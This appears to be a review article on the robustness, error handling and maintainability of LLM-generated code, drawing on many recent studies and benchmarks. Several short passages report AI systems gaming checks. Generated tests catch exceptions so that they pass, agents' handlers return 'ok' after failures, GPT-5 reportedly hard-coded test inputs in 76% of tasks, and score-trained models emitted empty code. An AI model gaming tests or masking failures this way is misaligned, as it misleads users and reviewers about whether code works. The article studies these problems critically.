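Try-catch blocks are easy to count, and *CatchAll* (2026) found that they make up over 85% of the explicit exception-handling code in 3,200 Android projects. But programmers prevent many failures with an ordinary `if`, so Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code*, counted conditions as well. They gave 230 Java tasks from open-source projects to four small open models and compared each generated method with the human one. Their main score is

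RRI = (shared conditions + α × extra conditions) / conditions in the human code − 1

where RRI stands for Relative Robustness Index, shared conditions appear in both versions and extra ones only in the generated code. A negative score is supposed to mean that the generated code is less robust.

Li and colleagues set α to 1, which simplifies the score. Every condition in the generated code is either shared with the human method or extra, so the numerator is the number of conditions the model wrote. If the human method checks whether a list is null and whether it is empty, a generated method with only the null check scores 1/2 − 1 = −0.5. A method with two irrelevant conditions scores 0, the same as one with both of the right checks. The score also counts conditions in loops and ordinary decisions, which may have nothing to do with faults.

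Among methods that compiled, 43.1% scored below zero on average, 42.9% scored zero and 14.1% scored above it. Li and colleagues conclude that 43.1% of the generated code is less robust than human code, but the figure shows only that this code has fewer conditions. Some of it was wrong. The models passed the tests on only 34% to 49% of the tasks, and a method that leaves out a feature also leaves out that feature's conditions. The models were small, with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, and date from 2024. Try-catch blocks were rare in both generated and human code, at about 3% of methods.

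The manual analysis is better evidence. Li and colleagues read 400 of the low-scoring methods and found nine patterns. Seven are omissions:

- a check for null
- a check for a specific value, such as a length of zero
- a check that a value is within range
- a check of a true-or-false setting
- a check of a value's type
- an assertion, which stops the program if something that should always be true is false
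- exception handling

Four of the six types of problem are omissions, which account for about 90% of the problems. Missing null checks are the most common. The other two types are faulty conditions, which either use an undefined name or put a boundary in a different place, such as `<` instead of `<=`. About 70% of the problems were in the first line of the method, where programmers usually validate input.

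When the models left out a needed check, `if` was still among their three most likely next tokens in 69% of cases. Li and colleagues used this finding in a tool called RobGen, which has two techniques. The first raises the score of `if` during generation whenever it ranks second or third. The second examines the finished method and, if the first line has no `if`, inserts one and asks the model to complete it.

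RobGen reduced the share of low-scoring code, for example from 56.5% to 35.7% for DeepSeekCoder-1.3B with the first technique. However, a tool that adds conditions will almost inevitably improve a score that counts them. With both techniques, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B's average rose from 1.97 conditions per method to 5.65, while human methods averaged 2.03. Its code contained 42% of the human conditions before and only 50% after, so the human author had not written most of the new conditions.

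The effect on correctness was mixed. In the cases that Li and colleagues describe, the pass rate rose by up to 3.0 percentage points for some models and fell by up to 2.6 for others, a difference of six or seven tasks. They also tried prompting models for robust code, with less consistent results. One instruction in that prompt was to "avoid throwing exceptions if possible", which could encourage a model to hide failures.

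### How error masking works

More error handling can make a program worse. A needless check, such as testing for null when the caller has already done so, is a minor fault that adds a branch and may leave readers wondering how the value could be null. Catching exceptions too broadly is more serious, because the program can then continue with wrong data.

Version C of the mean-of-a-file program returns 0 after any error. Suppose a company uses it to average daily sales at each of four shops, and then averages the four results. The true means are 50, 60, 70 and 80, so the correct answer is 65. If the last shop's file is missing, version A stops with a message that names the file. Version C returns 0 for that shop, and the company's average becomes (50 + 60 + 70 + 0)/4 = 45. Someone may then investigate a 31% fall in sales that never happened. A single word in a file of 10,000 valid numbers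 would have the same effect, because version C discards the whole file.

A broad handler also hides programming mistakes. If `numbers` were misspelled in the `return` line of version C, Python would raise an exception on every file, and the function would always return 0. It would still pass the one test of the three whose correct answer is 0.

Counting try blocks would make version C appear more robust than A or B, since only C has a handler. Li and colleagues' condition score would not distinguish A from C, because neither contains a condition. A reviewer has to look at what the handler does to detect the problem. Catching every exception is reasonable at the outermost level of a web server, for instance, if the handler logs the error and returns a failure message to the user. The server can then keep serving other users, and nobody mistakes the failure for a result.

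### Error handling by coding agents

Broad exception handlers are common in code that agents add to real projects. In the commits that Liu and colleagues analysed, they account for 41,374 issues, or 8.5% of all the issues found. Some of these handlers are probably legitimate, and the study covers only AI-authored commits, so the count doesn't show whether people write fewer of them.

Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, made that comparison with a scanner that looks for code likely to conceal failures. In one example, a function tries to save data and, if this fails, logs a warning and returns the status "ok". Someone reading the log may notice, but the program that called the function will continue as if the data had been saved. Parris scanned 955 files from agents' pull requests and 955 human-written files in the same languages and of similar size.

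| | AI-attributed files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| Exception-handling failures | 263 | 185 |
| Background tasks without supervision | 80 | 96 |
| Scattered fallbacks | 33 | 35 |
| High-severity findings of all kinds, per file | 0.435 | 0.242 |

The AI-attributed files had 42% more exception-handling failures, but they did about as well or better on several other checks. This makes it less likely that the scanner flags agents' code more often regardless of the check.

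The evidence is only suggestive. Parris designed the checks after seeing this kind of fault in AI-assisted projects, so they may be better at catching agents' faults than people's. The AI-attributed files came from 135 repositories, about seven files each, while the human files came from 279, with at most four each. A few poorly written projects could therefore affect the AI figures more than the human ones. In an earlier pilot with 100 Python files per group, the two groups had almost the same rate of high-severity findings, but in the larger comparison, AI-attributed Python had more than twice as many as human Python. Parris also notes that a flagged pattern is not always a defect.

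Parris suggests that training could cause error masking, because human raters may penalise a visible crash more than a plausible wrong answer. This explanation fits how version C gets past its tests, but nobody tested the explanation in this study. Parris proposes testing it more directly by comparing models before and after training on human feedback.

Agents leave out error handling too. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined 945 build files (instructions for assembling a program) that agents had changed. An analyser flagged missing error handling 63 times. It found no problems in 824 files, mostly because the changes were simple.

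When agents do write error handling, tests seldom run it. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, ran the test suites of projects that had merged agents' pull requests and recorded which added lines the tests executed.

| Added lines that no test executed | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| In try-catch blocks | 81.0% | 86.0% |
| Raising an exception | 82.3% | 67.5% |
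| Assigning a value | 63.1% | 16.1% |
| `if` statements | 62.5% | 13.3% |

The contrast is sharpest in Java, but the Java figure for try-catch is based on only 43 lines, versus 1,356 in Python. In Python, tests missed most of the ordinary code as well. Dipongkor and colleagues did not measure human pull requests, and developers may neglect to test their own error handling just as often. Either way, a passing test run is weak evidence that an agent's error handling works.

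Generated tests can mask the errors they are meant to detect. *BreakGuard* (2026) used language models to write tests that should fail when an update to a software library breaks programs that use it. The models often wrapped the library call in a try-catch block, so if the new version raised an exception, the block caught it and the test passed.

### When a missing check is a functional flaw

Researchers classify missing checks inconsistently. One of the Java methods in Li and colleagues' study fails its tests because it doesn't check for missing inputs, which makes the omission a functional failure as well as a lack of robustness. *Unseen Horizons* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reviews generated C functions that passed their projects' official tests. In one function from Redis, a widely used database, the human version returns immediately if a pointer (a variable that holds a memory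 address) is null, while the generated version uses the pointer without checking and could crash. Zhang and colleagues call this a non-functional issue.

The specification is a better guide than the tests, and there are three cases. In the first, the specification defines what should happen. For example, the description of another Redis function in the same study requires it to send a null reply if it receives a null string. Code without that check gives the wrong result, even if no test covers it.

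In the second case, the specification rules out the input by requiring the file to contain at least one number, so version A is correct without a check. The check may still be worth adding, because callers make mistakes, but leaving it out is not a functional flaw.

Most disputes concern the third case, where the specification doesn't mention the input. Someone whose program has just crashed on an empty file could fairly say that it doesn't work, and that nobody should have to ask for code that handles one. But no program can handle every possible fault, so if every unmentioned fault counted, no program would be correct. The answer often depends on how the code is likely to be used. A function that reads files uploaded by strangers will certainly receive bad ones, so it has to handle them to work correctly, while the same function may never receive any in a script that reads files from one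 trusted program.

People often complete the specification after the code fails. Tufano and colleagues found 44 cases of missing edge-case handling. In the conversations among these cases, a developer usually asks for code, runs it and reports an error, and the model responds that its code didn't handle that case. Tufano and colleagues advise developers to check whether generated code assumes ideal input, and what it does with missing, null or malformed data.

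A specification can also require or permit a crash. Stopping is usually right when the program has no correct way to continue and somebody can fix the cause, as with a missing sales file. It is also right when an assertion fails, because the program is in a state its author thought impossible and further work may damage good data. A program should instead continue with reduced service when stopping would do more harm. For example, a web server should reject one bad request without shutting down for everyone, and a medical device may need to switch to a safe setting. A program that does stop must not corrupt data by leaving its work half finished.

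### Fuzzing

Researchers can measure robustness more directly by trying to make a program fail. A fuzzer takes valid inputs, alters them at random, runs the program on huge numbers of these variants and records which ones make it crash or hang.

Chong, Yao and Neamtiu (2024) made an early comparison of human and generated code in *Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful*. They had GPT-4o write C programs for 15 common data structures and algorithms, based on the function declarations of existing human programs, and fuzzed both sets.

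| | GPT-4o | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct crashes, every program fuzzed | 451 | 364 |
| Distinct crashes, the 12 tasks with both versions fuzzed | 334 | 364 |
| Distinct hangs, every program fuzzed | 12 | 6 |
| Distinct hangs, the 12 tasks with both versions fuzzed | 11 | 6 |

Chong and colleagues report that GPT-4o's code had 23.9% more crashes than the human-written code. But that comparison covers 15 generated programs and only 12 human ones, because bugs in the other three human programs made them impossible to fuzz. On the 12 tasks with results for both, GPT-4o's code had 8% fewer crashes. It still had more hangs, though the numbers are small.

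Counting crashes can also penalise defensive code. The human program for graphs (networks of connected points) has assertions that stop it if the requested size is negative or memory runs out. GPT-4o's version has neither check. The fuzzer recorded 40 crashes for the human program and 25 for GPT-4o's. But fuzzers normally count a failed assertion as a crash, so some of the 40 may be assertions working as intended.

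GPT-4o wrote little defensive code. Its data-structure and algorithm programs averaged 103.5 lines, compared with 192.1 for human-written ones. Chong and colleagues attribute the difference partly to missing checks and simplified features. Improta and colleagues later suspected the same cause for the short generated functions in their own study.

A fuzzer that records only crashes and hangs would report no problems in version C. To catch error masking, the tester also has to specify what the program should do with bad input and check that it does.

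### Fault injection

Fault injection tests a program by making something go wrong. A tester might fill the disk, cut off the network, stop the program partway or insert a small defect into one of its components. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares ways of generating such defects for the cloud software OpenStack. It explains that the choice of fault matters because a defect that stops a service from starting tests something different from one that lets the service continue and spread inconsistent data.

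*Safe by Accident* (Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar, 2026) applied fault injection to 9,100 generated Python solutions. Ten models each attempted 24 everyday jobs, such as refunding an order or sending queued emails. The researchers stopped each working solution just before it changed a database or file or sent an email, then ran it again as an operator would. They checked whether the crash had left the data half updated and whether the second run had repeated any work.

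In one example, a function refunds an order worth 50 by adding 50 to the customer's credit and then marking the order as refunded. Suppose the program stops between the two steps and is then run again. By default, Python's SQLite library groups such changes into a transaction, which the database saves either completely or not at all. The unfinished refund disappears, and the second run gives the customer 50. But many applications use autocommit mode, which saves each change immediately. The first 50 then stays in the account while the order still looks unrefunded, so the second run brings the total refunded to 100.

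With a plain prompt, a crash left the data half updated in 39% of working solutions, even with the library's default protection. The figure was 8% for jobs that used only a database, 60% for jobs that combined a database with something outside it, such as an email, and 68% for jobs that used only files. A database can't take back an email, but Mahmud and colleagues had told the models that the email service would ignore a repeat if the code supplied a fixed identifier. Many solutions didn't supply one.

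Much of the database code's apparent safety also came from the library. Of the working database solutions that survived every crash in the default mode, 54% left half-updated data in autocommit mode. The share ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 77% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. Some of this code would probably get past a reviewer because it uses Python's `with conn:`, which looks like it starts a transaction but doesn't in autocommit mode.

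Exception handling made almost no difference to whether data survived a crash. Mahmud and colleagues simulated each crash both as an exception that the code could catch and by ending the program outright, and the results differed for only 5 solutions. Whether the data survived depended on the order and grouping of the changes, which a count of try blocks or conditions would not measure.

These rates depend on the 24 jobs, which the researchers chose because crashes can affect them. The study has no human baseline, and people may rely on the same library default without knowing it. But it does compare the code models write by default with the code they write when asked for more. Adding the sentence "This code will run in production" reduced the share of database code that was unsafe in autocommit mode from 54% to 43% for the four mostly larger and newer models that the researchers used through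 online services, and from 78% to 73% for the six they ran themselves. Asking explicitly for data that stays consistent after a crash, and for code that is safe to run again, helped every model. The stronger models could also repair nearly all of the unsafe solutions when asked, although they often didn't write safe code without being asked.

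## Whether quality rises with correctness

If models that pass more tests also wrote better code in every other respect, the pass rate would be enough to choose between them. Measuring length, comments, structure and robustness separately is worthwhile only if they vary among programs that all pass, and it is more useful if people can improve them without making the code less correct. Versions A, B and C of the mean-of-a-file program show that these qualities can vary among passing programs, but not how often they do.

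Kadam cites an early figure from Liu and others, who found style or maintainability issues in 1,930 of 4,066 ChatGPT solutions (47%). That count isn't limited to solutions that passed, so some of the issues may be in incorrect programs.

### Quality among programs that pass

In *Beyond Functional Correctness: Static Code Quality Profiling of LLM-Generated Code*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) analysed 65,663 Python programs that 73 models wrote for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of up to 1,055 programming-contest problems. They ran the static analysers Pylint, Radon and SonarQube on each model's first attempt at each problem. They then repeated the analysis on passing programs alone, because an incomplete program can look short and simple.

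The table gives averages for six of the models, using only programs that passed problems of medium difficulty.

| Model | Lines of code | Comment lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Pylint findings per 100 lines | SonarQube maintainability issues per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 21.8 | 7.3 | 10.6 | 34.1 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4 | 16.5 | 10.5 | 53.1 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.9 | under 0.1 | 11.5 | 39.7 | 5.1 |
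| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 18.1 | 4.8 | 8.0 | 53.9 | 4.8 |
| Mistral Large | 18.1 | 2.3 | 7.9 | 37.6 | 8.4 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 26.2 | under 0.1 | 12.7 | 129.5 | 5.4 |

The number of comments varies most between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote more than 16 comment lines per program and DeepSeek-R1 wrote almost none, although their code was about equally long. The density of SonarQube issues varies much less. For nine of the ten models with full figures, it was between 4.8 and 6.0 issues per 100 lines.

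The analysers also rank the models differently. Claude Opus 4 has the lowest density of SonarQube issues but the second-highest density of Pylint findings. Nemotron's total includes about 91 Pylint warnings per 100 lines, and the rate is similar on easy and hard problems. This suggests one coding pattern repeated on nearly every line rather than many separate faults.

The Maintainability Index is misleading here because Radon's version can add as many as 29 points for comments. Gemini's passing programs average 76.0 and DeepSeek's 53.2, although the programs are similar in length and complexity, so most of the gap probably comes from the number of comments, regardless of their content.

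In a smaller C# study, *Benchmarking the Titans*, Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad (2026) gave four older models 85 tasks adapted from HumanEval. They found almost no correlation across the 340 solutions between the share of tests passed and a composite quality score (r = 0.075), and concluded that correctness and quality are independent.

The correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion because only 16 of the 340 solutions failed, and a correlation can't show much when one of the two quantities hardly varies. Correctness is also one of the five equally weighted parts of the quality score. The paper describes another part inconsistently, as execution speed in one place and as documentation and null checks in another.

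Better evidence in the same data comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4, which passed 98.3% and 96.4% of the tests on average but wrote code with an average cyclomatic complexity of 2.47 and 5.16. Part of any program's complexity comes from its task, and the complexity of one model's solutions predicted 40% to 48% of the variation in another's. Much of the remaining variation could come from differences between models that pass equally often.

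Sonar's researchers compared whole models instead of single programs. In a preprint that Kadam quotes, they found "no direct correlation" between a model's pass rate and the number of issues in its passing solutions. But they compared only a few models, and with six, for example, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be distinguishable from chance. The types of issues they found are more informative. Code smells made up over 90% of the issues for every model, and testing a program's outputs can't detect most code smells.

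### Why programs and models give different answers

Kadam's results for thirteen current models seem to contradict all this. Models that solved more problems from recent contests had fewer maintainability issues per 1,000 lines (a correlation of −0.96) and got higher scores from an LLM judge (0.90).

Quality can be almost unrelated to correctness across programs and still rise with it across models. Suppose three models pass 20%, 50% and 80% of their tasks, and their programs have average quality scores of 3.0, 3.3 and 3.6 out of 5. Within each model, passing programs are no better written than failing ones, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 because the tasks differ. Across the three models, the correlation between pass rate and average quality is exactly 1. Across individual programs, with equal numbers from each model, the correlation between passing and quality is

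r = 0.06 / (0.5 × 1.03) ≈ 0.12

where 0.06 is the covariance, 0.5 the standard deviation of passing (counted as 1 or 0) and 1.03 the standard deviation of quality. Averaging over many programs cancels most of the variation between tasks, so a small difference between models becomes easy to see. A team choosing a model can use the correlation across models. Someone reviewing one passing program learns almost nothing from it.

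Pooling programs from different models can even reverse a comparison. Huang and colleagues found that passing programs tend to be longer than failing ones across their whole collection. But for each of the ten models with full figures, the programs that passed medium problems were shorter than that model's average for those problems, so its failing programs must have been longer. The reversal probably occurs because stronger models write longer code and also supply more of the passing programs.

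The models differ less in quality than Kadam's correlation of −0.96 might suggest. Between gpt-oss-120b and Claude Opus 5.5, the pass rate rises from 21.9% to 69.8%, while maintainability issues fall by 27%, from 29.2 to 21.4 per 1,000 lines. Kadam scored failing programs along with passing ones, so wrong code may account for part of the gap. The prompts for the maintainability tasks also named a quality requirement, so the results partly reflect how well each model follows instructions.

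The direction can also depend on the metric. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 models on RACE, a benchmark that includes the Maintainability Index of generated classes. Across those models, the correlation between correctness and the index is about −0.45. The most correct model, o1-mini, had the lowest index (64.4), while a version of CodeLlama that got only 19.2% of tasks right had the highest (85.3). The index is higher for short code, so incomplete classes can score well.

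Results also vary between benchmarks. When Huang and colleagues repeated their analysis on HumanEval with 29 of the models, code from models with higher pass rates tended to have fewer findings and a higher Maintainability Index. On LiveCodeBench, the more correct models mainly wrote longer and more complex code.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, compares correctness and quality more directly by publishing the share of correct solutions alongside a score that also covers readability, documentation and modularity. In Kadam's tests, the frontier models scored only 1.25 to 7.59 points lower when quality was included. An LLM judge awards the quality marks, so the size of the drop depends on how strict that judge is, but such a small drop is a reason to doubt that most correct code from current models is badly written.

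### Changing quality at equal cost

Kadam's systematic review covers 628 studies, from July 2021 to October 2026, of techniques for improving generated code. The techniques target maintainability (including readability), speed or security. Only 70 of the studies measured any of these qualities other than the one they targeted.

The review counts 561 cases in which a technique improved its target. Correctness also improved in 257 of them, did not clearly change in 51, fell in 27 and was mixed in 65. The papers give no correctness result for the other 161. These counts do not reflect the size of each effect, and a language model extracted them from the papers, though Kadam reviewed its output.

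Many techniques call the model several times, and extra calls alone can improve both correctness and quality. To separate the two effects, Kadam compared each technique with best-of-n sampling, which spends the same calls more simply:

1. Ask the model for n solutions to the same task.
2. Discard any that fail the examples in the prompt.
3. Run static analysers on the rest and weight their findings.
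4. Keep the solution with the lowest weighted total.

If one of four solutions fails an example and the others have totals of 9, 5 and 3, the procedure keeps the one with 3. The model doesn't revise any of the solutions, so the whole gain comes from choosing among them.

Kadam ran ten techniques, including best-of-n and an analyser loop, on four models. The loop shows the model up to three analyser findings per round and keeps a revision if it has fewer findings and still passes the examples.

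| Model | Measure | One call | Best of four | Analyser loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Issues per 1,000 lines | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 |
| | Judge's score (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Issues per 1,000 lines | 29.2 | 21.8 | 11.3 |
| | Judge's score (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Issues per 1,000 lines | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 |
| | Judge's score (1–5) | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
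| Gemma 4 26B | Issues per 1,000 lines | 28.9 | 20.7 | 10.8 |
| | Judge's score (1–5) | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.84 |

The analyser loop removed more than 60% of the issues that a single call left. The issue counts favour the loop because they include reports from the same analysers that the model had to satisfy in the loop. The judge preferred the best of four, but for three of the four models the loop's code scored above code from a single call, so this preference doesn't show that the loop made the code worse. When Kadam and a colleague rated a sample of 440 programs, the loop's code scored only 0.14 points below the best of four, well within the margin of error.

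Asking for quality did not help. With one call, adding a quality instruction raised issues by 4.0 to 7.1 per 1,000 lines, depending on the model. The programs also became 9% to 14% longer and had more issues each, so the increase isn't a side effect of dividing by length. Complexity and the judge's scores barely changed. However, the prompts already contained the benchmark's own requirement, so this tested the effect of adding general advice to a specific request. In SlopCodeBench, where the plain prompt did not mention quality, specific advice about structure reduced erosion considerably.

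Best-of-four also gives the clearest evidence that quality can improve without a loss of correctness. It reduced issues and raised the judge's score for all four models, although its ranking didn't use the judge. On contest problems published after the models' training, its pass rate ranged from 1.8 points below to 3.3 points above that of a single call, which is within the margin of error. Kadam's test could have missed a loss of up to about six points, and it measured quality and correctness on different tasks.

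On HumanEval+, some techniques appeared to reduce correctness. Gemma 4 31B's pass rate was 9.9 points lower with the analyser loop than with a single call. No comparable loss appeared on the newer problems. The models may have memorised HumanEval+ solutions, which revision would disrupt, or the loss may occur because a model that already passes 96% of the tasks has more correct solutions to break than wrong ones to fix.

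Kadam then compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. Judging by point estimates, 51 improved their target compared with a single call. Only one, CodeChain, beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error on its main measure, while 22 did worse by more than that margin. Chance alone would produce about two such wins among 66 techniques, so CodeChain's result is not convincing.

This result is stronger evidence against spending extra resources on the techniques than against their usefulness. Only 15 of the 66 target readability or maintainability. The main measure for those is Pylint's score, which favors best-of-n because it uses Pylint to choose its solutions.

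### Steering a model towards readable code

Another way to change quality separately from correctness is to alter a model's internal activity while it writes code. Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, propose doing this for comment density, naming and cyclomatic complexity.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers collect examples that differ in one feature, such as well-named and badly named code, and compare the hidden states they produce. The main direction of the difference becomes a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the hidden state pushes the model towards code with that feature, without any retraining:

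new state = old state + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + c₃v₃

Each v is the steering vector for one feature, and each c sets how strongly to apply it. A beginner could ask for more comments and an expert for fewer. Steering towards more comments might also change the structure of the code, so the method makes the three vectors perpendicular to reduce interference.

Gao and colleagues derive a lower bound on the gain in readability and an upper bound on the harm to correctness. They build on work by Wolf and others, who found that the benefit of steering grows in proportion to its strength, while the harm to other abilities grows with the square of its strength. If so, halving the strength halves the benefit but cuts the harm to a quarter, and gentle steering could improve readability with little harm to correctness.

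The theory covers the model's answers to questions about code, such as whether a snippet is readable, not the programs it writes. In a pilot with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, steering that improved these answers also made the model more likely to generate readable code. But the method defines readable code partly by comment density, so it could push a model towards version B, which has a comment on every line. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which users of closed models don't have.

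### Default and requested quality

A model's default quality is the quality of its code when the prompt doesn't mention quality. Requested quality is how well the model meets quality requirements stated in the prompt. A model can be good at one and poor at the other. For example, it might always write clear Python with names like `total_price` but fail to switch to `totalPrice` when the prompt requires it.

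RACE mostly measures whether code has the qualities its prompts request, such as a naming style, a maximum line length, comments on each line or function, or a set number of functions. A solution counts only if it is correct and meets the requirement. GPT-4o did both on 78.6% of the naming tasks but only 35.2% of the tasks that specified the number of functions.

Zheng and colleagues also found that models had trouble departing from their usual style. Python programmers normally separate words in names with underscores. When asked to use capital letters instead, many models complied less than 30% of the time. When prompts combined five requirements, almost every model's success rate fell close to zero. Some of that fall would occur even if combining requirements added no difficulty, because a model that meets each of five unrelated requirements 60% of the time will meet all five only about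 8% of the time (0.6⁵).

Asking for comments tended to raise correctness, while limiting length tended to lower it. Writing comments may have helped by making the models work through the problem in steps. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

NoFunEval, another older benchmark, asks models to improve existing code in a specified way. According to Kadam, it scores many edits by their similarity to a reference edit, so a good improvement that differs from the reference gets a low score. Its low results may therefore understate what the models could do.

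Newer tests use instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on function length. SWE-IF has 30 kinds of these instructions. CIFE, by Gunnu, Guttula and Patel (2025), has 1,000 tasks with constraints in 13 categories. Under strict scoring, models met the constraints in 39% to 66% of cases. Automatic checking makes scores repeatable, but it favours requirements that are easy to count. For example, Version B would fully satisfy a request for a comment on every line.

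Default quality matters most for people who don't know what to ask for. Someone who has never heard of error masking is unlikely to tell a model to avoid it. Requested quality matters more to a team that needs code to follow its written standards. A high score on RACE or CIFE is good evidence of requested quality but not of default quality.

### What happens when a score becomes the target

Any single quality score can improve while the code gets no better. Suppose a static analyser warns about `except Exception` in version C, and a model has to remove the warning. It could replace the handler with this:

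```python
    except (OSError, ValueError, ZeroDivisionError):
        return 0
```

The warning disappears because the handler now names three specific exceptions. But those exceptions still cover a missing file, a word among the numbers and an empty file, so the function still returns a misleading 0 in every case where it did before.

Real revisions have similar problems. Kadam cites a user study of the tool CORE in which reviewers rejected 55.11% of the revisions that had satisfied the analyser CodeQL.

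Formulas are just as easy to satisfy. Islam and others found that effectively empty output got a Maintainability Index of 100 and had no code smells. Radon's version of the index can also reward useless comments. It adds the term 50 sin(√(2.4C)) inside the same bracket as the other terms, where C is the percentage of comment lines, converted to radians. If every line has a comment, as in version B, the term adds 26 points.

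Training on such a score makes the problem worse, because the model learns to do whatever raises the score. Yao and others found that a model rewarded only for quality learned to write empty code or nothing but comments. The usual remedy is to reward passing tests as well. Kadam did this with the two Gemma models, rewarding code that passed its tests and had no analyser findings. The trained models' code had about a third fewer issues per 1,000 lines than best-of-four output from the untrained models. The judge's scores were similar or slightly higher, so the code had not become trivial.

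Tests can be gamed too. Kadam cites a benchmark designed to detect programs that recognise the test inputs instead of solving the task, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks. Such a program passes its tests and may also pass an analyser's checks, but it is useless for any other input.

Memorised answers have a similar effect. To imitate a model that had seen the test solutions, Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on them. After ten rounds, it passed 97.6% of HumanEval+, compared with 22.6% for the same model trained on other code. Its compliance with requests for comments had already fallen from 47% to 2.4% after the first round. The model had mostly learned to repeat particular solutions and had stopped adapting them to what the prompt asked for.

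Kadam recommends checking improvements with a measure that was not used to produce them, such as human ratings for code revised with an analyser. The check also has to cover correctness, because otherwise an empty program can get the best score.

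## Effects on maintenance

Extra lines, redundant comments and tangled functions harm a project only if they slow down later changes or let a fault go undetected. *MaintainCoder* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 60% to 80% of software's lifetime cost comes after release. If so, a small slowdown in every later change could outweigh a large saving when the code is first written. But most studies measure the code itself rather than the work of changing it.

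### Developers extending someone else's code

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Echoes of AI*. They timed developers extending code that strangers had written with or without an AI assistant, and they published their plan before collecting data.

In the first phase, developers added a feature to the recipe search of a Java web application with about 2,500 lines of code. They submitted 39 working solutions written with an AI assistant, mostly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and 37 written without one. In the second phase, the researchers randomly gave each new developer one of these solutions and asked them to make a further change to the search without AI. Of the 75 who finished, 40 had received AI-assisted code.

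| Result of the second phase | AI-assisted code | Code written without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
| Average CodeHealth (1–10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Average self-rated productivity (1–5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

CodeHealth is a score that falls with each code smell, and test coverage is the share of lines that the tests run. None of these differences is convincing given its p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two kinds of code were equal.

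The trial is too small to show that the two kinds of code are equally easy to change. The 95% interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. The researchers planned for 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave the trial an 80% chance of detecting a large effect, 57% for a medium one and 17% for a small one. The times are also imprecise because nearly half of the participants across both phases had not worked in a single sitting, and for most of them the researchers replaced the recorded times with the participants' own estimates.

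Two kinds of selection could have affected the result. Randomisation balanced the groups of developers who extended the code, but not the groups who wrote it. The people who used AI in the first phase preferred working that way, and fewer of them were advanced Java programmers. A separate analysis adjusted for their skill and found that code from habitual AI users took 12.6% less time to extend, with an interval from 46% less to 33% more. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. If one kind of code made more people give up, the completion times would not reflect it.

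The original developer's code influenced what the next developer wrote. Among those extending AI-assisted code, 18% introduced a long compound condition, compared with 3% of the others. Those extending code written without AI more often introduced methods that pass around many plain numbers and strings (26% compared with 8%). Each group introduced a different code smell more often, which fits their similar CodeHealth scores. Borg works for CodeScene, the company that makes CodeHealth.

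The experiment provides little evidence about verbosity. The median AI-assisted solution added 123 lines and the median solution without AI added 166. Four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, and one added 10,788, about 90% of which were comments, tests and a styling library. There were too few such large additions to show how they affected the next developer's work. The experiment also covered only one short change to a small program, and it took place before coding agents were widely used.

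### Changing the requirement

Wang and colleagues replaced the second developer with a model, which let them test many more programs. Their benchmark, MaintainBench, contains over 500 Python tasks made by changing the requirements of existing programming problems. A change can add a feature, alter the inputs or outputs, or require a different data structure or specific error handling. For example, the program that computes the mean of the numbers in a file might also have to return the median, or raise a particular error when the file is empty.

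The test has three steps:

1. A model or a system of agents writes a program for the original task.
2. GPT-4o-mini edits the program to meet the changed requirement, whoever wrote the original.
3. The researchers run tests for the new requirement and count how many lines changed.

MaintainCoder, the proposed system, has separate agents that analyse the requirements, choose a design, criticise it, write the code and debug it. The table compares it with GPT-4o-mini alone and with two other multi-agent systems, on tasks based on xCodeEval. All the systems use GPT-4o-mini. A task counts as passed if at least one of five edits passes.

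| Author of the original program | Maintainability Index | Cyclomatic complexity | Passed after the change | Lines changed | Lines changed, relative to program length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 56.1 | 6.44 | 23.4% | 18.6 | 81.5% |
| AgentCoder | 60.9 | 8.34 | 18.0% | 22.3 | 42.3% |
| MapCoder | 63.6 | 8.15 | 15.6% | 21.2 | 43.2% |
| MaintainCoder | 60.5 | 2.72 | 27.3% | 19.8 | 21.6% |

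The Maintainability Index is highest for MapCoder's programs, which passed least often after the change. Cyclomatic complexity comes closer to the right order here. Wang and colleagues conclude that such metrics can't be trusted and that their own measures agree with each other. But one of those measures, the relative number of changed lines, has the same weakness as the index. By that measure, AgentCoder's programs needed about half as much change as GPT-4o-mini's, yet they passed less often. Differences in program length suggest why. Dividing the absolute number of changed lines by the relative number gives an average of very roughly 23 lines per program for GPT-4o-mini alone and 92 for MaintainCoder, so an edit of about 20 lines is a much larger share of a GPT-4o-mini program.

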